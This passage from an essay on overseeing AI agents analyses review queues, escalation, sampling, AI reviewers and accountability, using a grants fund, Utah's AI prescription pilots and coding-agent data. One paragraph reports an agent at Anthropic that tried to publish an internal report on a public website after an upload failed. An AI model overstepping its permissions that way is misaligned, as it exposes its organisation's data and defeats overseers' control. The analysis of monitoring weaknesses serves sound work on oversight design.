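The share of the company's pull requests that a person reviewed also fell, from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The remaining human reviews became less thorough. The company therefore had both a longer queue and less human review, which the arts fund's table treats as alternatives.

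The study found no sudden drop in quality. In the two weeks after developers merged an AI-written change, they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same place. One possible reason is that much of the earlier review had caught little, so the company lost little by dropping it. Some damage, such as code becoming hard to understand, would take longer than two weeks to appear.

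Fast acceptance of agents' changes in public projects is poor evidence that reviewers are keeping up, because a change that nobody reviews spends no time in a review queue. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the median agent-written pull request was accepted faster than the median human-written one in every month studied. But people also left more of the agents' changes unreviewed, although the gap was narrowing. In *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026), only 7,408 of 33,596 agent-written pull requests, or 22%, received any comment from a reviewer.

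Reviewers who do engage with AI-written code may have more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review when an AI had written the code. The company with the doubling target saw more comments on AI-written changes, but no more rounds. A fund or firm that staffs on the assumption that an AI's draft takes no longer to review than a person's could have too few reviewers.

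The choice of agent may matter more than the number. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five coding agents by how often developers later reversed their changes. Against the same baseline, the odds of a reversal were half as high for the best agent and 31% higher for the worst. The agents may not have had the same tasks, so some of that difference may come from the people who used them. One agent's pull requests were about eight times the usual size and waited longer for a first review. The fund could reduce the officer's work by replacing a poor drafting agent with a good one, even if the number of drafts stayed the same.

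The most widely quoted numbers on review queues come from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* reports the company's 2025 data on more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, but review time rose by 91%, the average pull request grew by 154%, and bugs rose by 9%. Faros has an interest in showing that companies need such measurements, and teams that adopt AI early may differ from other teams. Still, these teams approved almost twice as many changes while completing only about a fifth more tasks.

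Counting what agents write overstates output even more. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a study of coding sessions in which only 44% of the code agents wrote ended up in a commit. It also reports that the average change at Google needs about an hour of active attention between the request for review and final submission. Writing code faster does not shorten that hour unless agents also handle some of the reviewers' comments, and Google has built tools for this.

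A system at the payments company Stripe produces more than 1,300 pull requests a week. Reviewing them carefully, at 12 minutes each, would take 260 hours, which is the full review time of nearly nine grants officers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the figure does not show how closely anyone reads these changes, how many defects get through, or whether human review ever changed a result. Stripe could learn much more from how many changes its reviewers refused and why.

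## Reviewing fewer cases, and who answers for the rest

Once the grants officer's day is full, the arts fund can decide more applications only by hiring another reviewer or by letting some drafts take effect without a person's approval. It could send the officer only the risky or unusual cases, check a sample afterwards, have another AI review the drafts first, or ask someone to approve a rule that settles many cases at once. Each saves the officer time because no person examines some of the decisions, but an applicant or auditor may still want someone to explain them.

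### Sending up only the exceptions

Organisations used escalation long before AI. The economist Luis Garicano modelled it in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), and the practice is often called management by exception. Workers in the model learn to solve common problems, because learning about rare ones costs more than it is worth to someone who seldom meets them. They pass the rest to a manager who has learned the rarer answers. The manager spends time on every question, even those they can't answer, and this limits how many workers one manager can help:

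workers per manager = 1 ÷ (*h* × (1 − *F*))

*F* is the share of problems that workers solve themselves, and *h* is the fraction of the manager's time it would take to help one worker with every problem.

Careful review of one agent's daily drafts takes 240 of the officer's 360 minutes, so *h* is two thirds. If the officer reviews everything, *F* is zero and the formula gives the same 1.5 agents as before. If 80% of the drafts go out without review, the officer can handle 1 ÷ (⅔ × 0.2) = 7.5 agents, which produce 150 drafts a day.

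The formula makes escalation look better than it is. In Garicano's model, workers know when they don't have the answer, and nothing leaves the workshop until someone has solved the problem. An agent that counts a donation twice doesn't notice the mistake, so it doesn't escalate the case, and the formula would treat its draft as a solved problem.

Suppose the fund's agents produce 100 drafts, five of them with a serious fault, and the software escalates 20, including three of the faulty ones. The officer reviews those 20 carefully in 240 minutes and catches 80% of the three faults, or 2.4 on average. The other two faulty drafts are among the 80 that go out unreviewed, so an average of 2.6 faults get through.

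| What the officer does with 100 drafts | Minutes | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews all of them carefully | 1,200 | 1 |
| Reviews all of them quickly | 360 | 3 |
| Carefully reviews 20 picked at random | 240 | 4.2 |
| Carefully reviews the 20 escalated | 240 | 2.6 |

Escalation lets through slightly fewer faults than rushing does and takes two thirds as long. It may also keep the officer more alert, since 15% of the escalated drafts are faulty and people notice faults better when faults are more common. But this works only if the software chooses well which drafts to escalate. If it chose at random, more faults would get through than if the officer skimmed every draft.

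The simplest way to choose which cases to review is to have the agent flag the ones it is unsure about. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions with its models, gives some reason to think this can work. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic warns that it may still ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. An agent also can't flag a case it has no doubts about, and it had none about the double-counted donation.

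The fund can also escalate cases based on facts that don't depend on the agent's confidence, such as a large sum, a first-time applicant or a mismatch between the accounts and the bank statements. Checking for a mismatch would have caught the museum's donation, if someone had thought to compare the two documents. How much to escalate depends on the work. The best guard in Turan's simulation escalated 64% of actions, but about two thirds of those actions were dangerous.

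### The two drafts nobody saw

The officer could not have caught the two faulty drafts that never reached them. But if all the fund's letters carry the officer's name, an angry applicant will ask for the officer, who then becomes a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a decision made by software. The agent is no longer advisory for those 80 drafts, because they take effect without anyone's approval.

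The director of the arts fund probably decided that the 80 drafts could go out unread, and should answer for the two faults. The director could have found out that about one in forty of the unread drafts was faulty. If a software company supplied the escalation threshold and the director never asked how many faults it missed, the director still chose to accept it. An officer who set the threshold freely would share the blame.

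Whether the director has a good answer depends on the cost of mistakes. Carefully reviewing the other 80 drafts would cost $960 in officer time and prevent 1.6 more bad decisions, or $600 each. If a bad decision typically costs $18,000, it is hard to defend leaving those drafts unread unless the fund can't find another officer. The director could easily defend it if they were all for grants of a few hundred dollars. Escalation therefore works better when it accounts for both the likelihood and the cost of a mistake.

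Complaints will reveal some of the errors that escalation misses, but mainly wrongful refusals, because a museum that receives money it doesn't qualify for has no reason to complain. The fund could let refused applicants ask the officer to review the decision, and focus most of its own checks on payments.

### Checking a sample afterwards

After reviewing the 20 escalated drafts, the officer has 120 minutes left. Suppose they spend 96 of those minutes reviewing eight of the other 80 drafts, picked at random. The chance that the eight include at least one of the two faulty drafts is 19%. Careful review misses some faults, so the chance that the officer finds one is about 15%.

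That is poor protection for this week's applicants. Sampling is more useful for finding out how often the unread drafts are wrong, but even this takes a while. After 20 such batches, the officer will have checked 160 drafts and found about three faults. That fits a true fault rate anywhere from roughly 0.5% to 5%, which is too wide a range for the director to judge whether the escalation rule is working well. The sample also has to be random, because an officer who picks drafts that look odd may find more faults but learn less about the rest.

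If the officer checks the sample before the letters go out, the fund can correct any errors the officer finds. A month later, the fund can still pay an applicant it wrongly refused, but it may not get money back from a museum that has spent it on scanning.

Clerks tend to take more care when they know that someone may check their work. There is little reason to expect this of an agent, so sampling improves its work only when someone reads the results and changes the instructions, the model or the escalation rule. Someone with the power to stop a sampled process should therefore be accountable for it. If an officer reports the same fault every month and the director does nothing, the officer has met their responsibility.

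### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A pilot programme in Utah combines escalation and sampling, and reduces review in stages. In October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, announced that the state had authorised its AI to issue first-time prescriptions for acne. Adults in Utah fill in a questionnaire on the company's app and scan their faces from five angles. Within about 15 minutes the software produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

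| Stage | Patients | What physicians review | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 100 | Every prescription, by two physicians independently | Before the patient receives it |
| Two | Up to 500 | Every case | Afterwards, at least weekly |
| Three | Later patients | A 10% sample, plus every escalation or side effect | The sample is monthly |

Stage one lasts at least four weeks and stage two at least eight. To move on, the company must get written approval from the state and meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events.

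In the first stage, the physicians are full approvers, because no patient gets a prescription without their consent. In the second, they can still find every mistake, but perhaps a week after the patient started using the cream. By the third, nine out of ten uneventful cases never reach a physician. Those cases would probably include a patient whose rash wasn't acne and who stopped the treatment without reporting anything.

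Meeting the safety targets is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if none of the first 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as 0.6%. That makes acne a sensible place to start, since serious harm should be rare anyway.

Physicians could meet the agreement target by approving everything without looking, which would produce 100% agreement. The less carefully they review, the sooner the pilot can move to a stage with less review. Having two physicians decide independently helps, as long as neither relies on the AI's draft. Their agreement would be more convincing if they wrote down their own treatment before seeing the AI's, or if the company inserted some wrong prescriptions to see whether they objected.

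Utah had already seen a dispute about this over a pilot run by another company, Doctronic, in which AI renews existing prescriptions. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then about 10% at random, according to Mondaq's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected that each refill needs a new clinical decision, because a patient may have developed side effects or started another medicine. It also complained that the state had gone ahead without consulting it.

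The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was approving every renewal in the first phase, and that the company had to demonstrate consistent safety before the next phase could begin. This answers the worry about the first phase, but the board's objection applies mostly to the last phase, when most patients will get a renewal that no clinician has considered. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often a clinician would have decided differently.

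Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, which would not meet Nolla's 95% target. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the state has started an independent review. Some disagreements may have been about details that made no difference to the patient.

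The doctor who signs a prescription normally answers for it. Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello told Marketplace, in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), that it is unclear whether Doctronic takes on the same responsibility for its AI. Courts haven't settled the question because few people have brought it to them. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, which could help pay a claim but doesn't determine who is liable.

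Nolla's contract with the state, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), partly settles who is accountable. It makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service. Nolla's terms of use may not exclude its liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output, and the company may not suggest that Utah endorses the product. Patients who suffer physical harm keep their right to sue under any law that the agreement doesn't waive. But the clause that preserves these remedies leaves out the state's professional licensing division, which normally enforces the rules on who may prescribe.

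A patient harmed in stage three would thus know whom to sue, unlike many people harmed by automated decisions, but would still need a legal claim. If no physician looked at the case, the patient would probably have to show that the company itself was at fault or that the law treats the software as a defective product.

### Having another AI look first

A second AI can check every draft without getting tired, so an organisation may prefer it to a person who checks a few. The best evidence for this comes from coding, where Anthropic tested the automated check that has replaced most permission requests in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one ordinary request changed into a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

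The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's performance stayed steady. The gap is too large to be easily explained by either the fact that testers in an artificial environment had less to lose than developers working on their own code or the fact that Anthropic sells the product.

In this experiment, adding a person after the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused just six of those, or 5%. A more attentive person might add more. Decisions also go back to the user if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

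These results probably overstate how well AI review would work for grant decisions. The check in Claude Code has a different task from the coding agent. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the report on a public website instead. The check blocked this without having to judge the report's quality. An AI that reviews the museum's application has to read the same accounts and answer the same question as the agent that drafted the decision. Language models share many errors, so the reviewer may also count the donation twice.

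Suppose the fund has an AI review the 80 drafts it doesn't escalate, and the reviewer sends five of them to the officer. If one of the two faulty drafts is among the five, the officer spends another hour and the number of faults that get through falls from 2.6 to 1.8. If the reviewer misses the same kinds of faults as the drafter and all five are sound, the officer spends the hour and 2.6 faults still get through. The director would see five referrals in both cases, so the fund would have to test the reviewer on drafts known to be faulty to tell them apart.

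Whoever deploys the AI reviewer is accountable for that test. The fund can't pass the duty to the reviewer, and the officer who receives the reviewer's five referrals can't know what it let through.

### Approving the rule

The fund could also have someone approve a rule so that the officer doesn't have to review most cases. For instance, the board might decide that any museum with audited accounts and a clean record can receive up to $2,000 without further review. One careful decision then covers hundreds of applications, and applicants can find out exactly why they qualified.

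Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, describe a way to make agents keep to such rules. Developers write a specification that lists the agents, the tools and data they may use, and the points at which the system must stop for a person. It also sets limits on what the agents may do, called a "behavioral envelope". Separate software checks each action against those limits as the system runs, so nobody has to rely on the agents to follow them. Luo and Leon-Garcia have built a prototype that demonstrates the main mechanisms.

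An envelope like this would reliably stop the fund's agent from paying $18,000 under the $2,000 rule, but not from paying $2,000 to a museum whose "audited accounts" it had misread, because that payment is within the limits. Such rules are much better at limiting what an agent does than at ensuring that its decisions are right. A wrong rule also produces the same error every time it is applied. The billing list that Cigna's doctors applied to 300,000 claims had this weakness, since one bad entry could affect every patient with that diagnosis.

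People also write rules that are too broad. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing certain commands to run without asking permission. For 5% of users, the rule allowed any command. Another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, because they let the agent run any program in a language such as Python. Many of these people presumably thought they were approving one tool. Judging a single payment is easier than imagining everything a rule will permit.

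Accountability moves to whoever approved the rule, which is an improvement if that person had the time and authority to consider it properly. At the arts fund, a board that votes on the $2,000 limit can defend it in public. The instructions the colleague wrote for the agent are also rules, but nobody approved them.

### What experienced users do

When they have the choice, many people approve individual steps less often as they get used to an agent. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

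Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents, but now do so by letting them work and stepping in when something goes wrong. On this view, a law requiring people to approve every action would slow them down without necessarily making anything safer.

The figures are consistent with that reading, but they don't show that the interruptions caught the mistakes that mattered. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of cases). In 17% of cases, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been unusually confident from the start. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval comes from people discovering the setting.

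The same study also found that, among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. People were therefore least involved in the tasks where errors would probably be hardest to find. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none.

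Watching the agent and interrupting it would help the grants officer much less, because nothing that happens while the agent writes a faulty draft would prompt the officer to step in.

By contrast, the *Financial Times* reported in March 2026 that Amazon, after a series of outages, would add a review step by requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed the link to AI, saying that only one of the incidents under discussion had involved an AI tool and that none had involved code written by AI. In that one incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki.

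A senior engineer may well notice things that a junior one would miss, so the reported rule meets the condition of competence. It does less to ensure that reviewers have enough time. In Garicano's model, a manager can help many workers because most problems never reach the manager, but under this rule, whether a change goes to a senior engineer depends on who wrote it and with what tool. If juniors use AI for nearly everything, senior engineers will have to review nearly all of their changes and will become the bottleneck. If Amazon's account is right, the rule might also have missed the wiki incident, because the problem there was the advice. A rule based on how many customers a change could affect would send senior engineers fewer changes, and probably more of the dangerous ones.

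### Limits on load and planted errors

Escalation can overload a reviewer as easily as full review can. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework commissioned by the Australian government, warns of oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene". At the arts fund, ten agents would produce 200 drafts a day and escalate 40, ten more than the officer can review carefully.

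One remedy is to cap the number of cases each reviewer gets. A cap of 30 a day would keep the officer from having to skim, but the fund would still have to decide what happens to the other ten. It could pause the agents, let the drafts wait, or raise the threshold so that fewer cases reach the officer. Raising the threshold is the most convenient option and the hardest to justify, because a museum's chance of getting a human review would then depend on how many other people applied that day. A cap does make somebody other than the officer choose, whereas without one the officer settles the matter alone by reading faster.

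Planted errors can test the escalation rule as well as the officer, if the fund inserts them before the software decides what to escalate. If the fund inserts 40 faulty drafts and 24 reach the officer, the rule escalates about 60% of such faults, give or take about 15 percentage points. The number of those 24 that the officer catches is the number that the whole process stops. The fund should take the errors from past audits and complaints where it can, since people who invent errors tend to invent ones they already know how to catch.

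With results like these, an organisation can adjust the amount of review according to how much harm a mistake could do, how easily someone could undo it, and how well the system has performed so far. This is sometimes called calibrated oversight, and the Utah pilot roughly follows it. Review should also increase when performance gets worse, but the conditions that ABC News describes cover only moving forward through the stages. If Nolla replaced its model in stage three, the old model's record would be weak evidence of how the new one performs, and there would be a good case for returning to full review for a while.

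### Answering for a process

When the person in charge cannot review every case, it makes sense to hold them accountable for the process. Financial law has done this for years, because nobody expects the head of a bank to check every transaction.

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after large accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that, as far as they know, each annual and quarterly report contains no materially false statement. They must also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent or catch errors and fraud. They confirm that they have evaluated these controls and told the auditors about serious weaknesses. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to ten years, or up to twenty if they do it wilfully.

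An executive who signs a report can't easily say that controls were someone else's job, but can still claim not to have known the report was false. Richard Scrushy, who ran the healthcare company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the certification rule. Several of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to a huge accounting fraud, but he said they had hidden it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. A fund director who certified an AI process could make the same defence, though software leaves a better record of what the director could have looked up.

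The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, depends less on what the manager knew. Each senior manager has a written statement of what they are responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can penalise the manager for failing to take "reasonable steps" to prevent it. The regulator has to prove the failure. An earlier version of the law would have made managers prove they had acted reasonably, but Parliament replaced it.

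A case at TSB shows how a manager can be held accountable for technology that someone else supplies. In 2018 the bank moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, fined the former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised its main supplier properly. He didn't have to inspect the code himself, but the regulator found that he should have questioned the supplier's assurances that it was ready.

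The same standard would suit the arts fund's director, although neither law applies to arts funds. Reasonable steps might include testing how many faulty drafts the escalation rule misses, giving the officer enough time for escalated cases, reading the results of the sample, and stopping the agent if they are bad. A director who had done all this could give the applicant a better answer about the two unseen faults than the officer could, honestly explaining how many such faults they had expected, why they had thought that number acceptable, and what they changed afterwards.

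The main objection to process duties is that they produce paperwork. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors increasingly check whether an organisation has a system of controls, and less often whether the work is good. A fund could write an excellent escalation policy, file a sampling report every month and still pay the wrong museums. Executives can also pass the duty down. Many who certify accounts under Sarbanes-Oxley first ask the managers below them to sign their own certificates. If the fund's director asked the officer to certify that the escalation rule was sound, the officer, who had the least say in the rule, would again take the blame.

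A test with planted errors is harder to reduce to paperwork than a policy is, because the fund can't produce the resulting number by filling in a form. Someone could still choose easy errors, so a regulator or auditor would need to pick some of them independently. These records also carry a risk for the person who keeps them. A director who left the threshold unchanged after monthly samples had shown the same misread accounts since spring would find it harder to claim reasonable steps than one who had never looked. The law can prevent this by also treating not looking as a failure, as the UK regime does.
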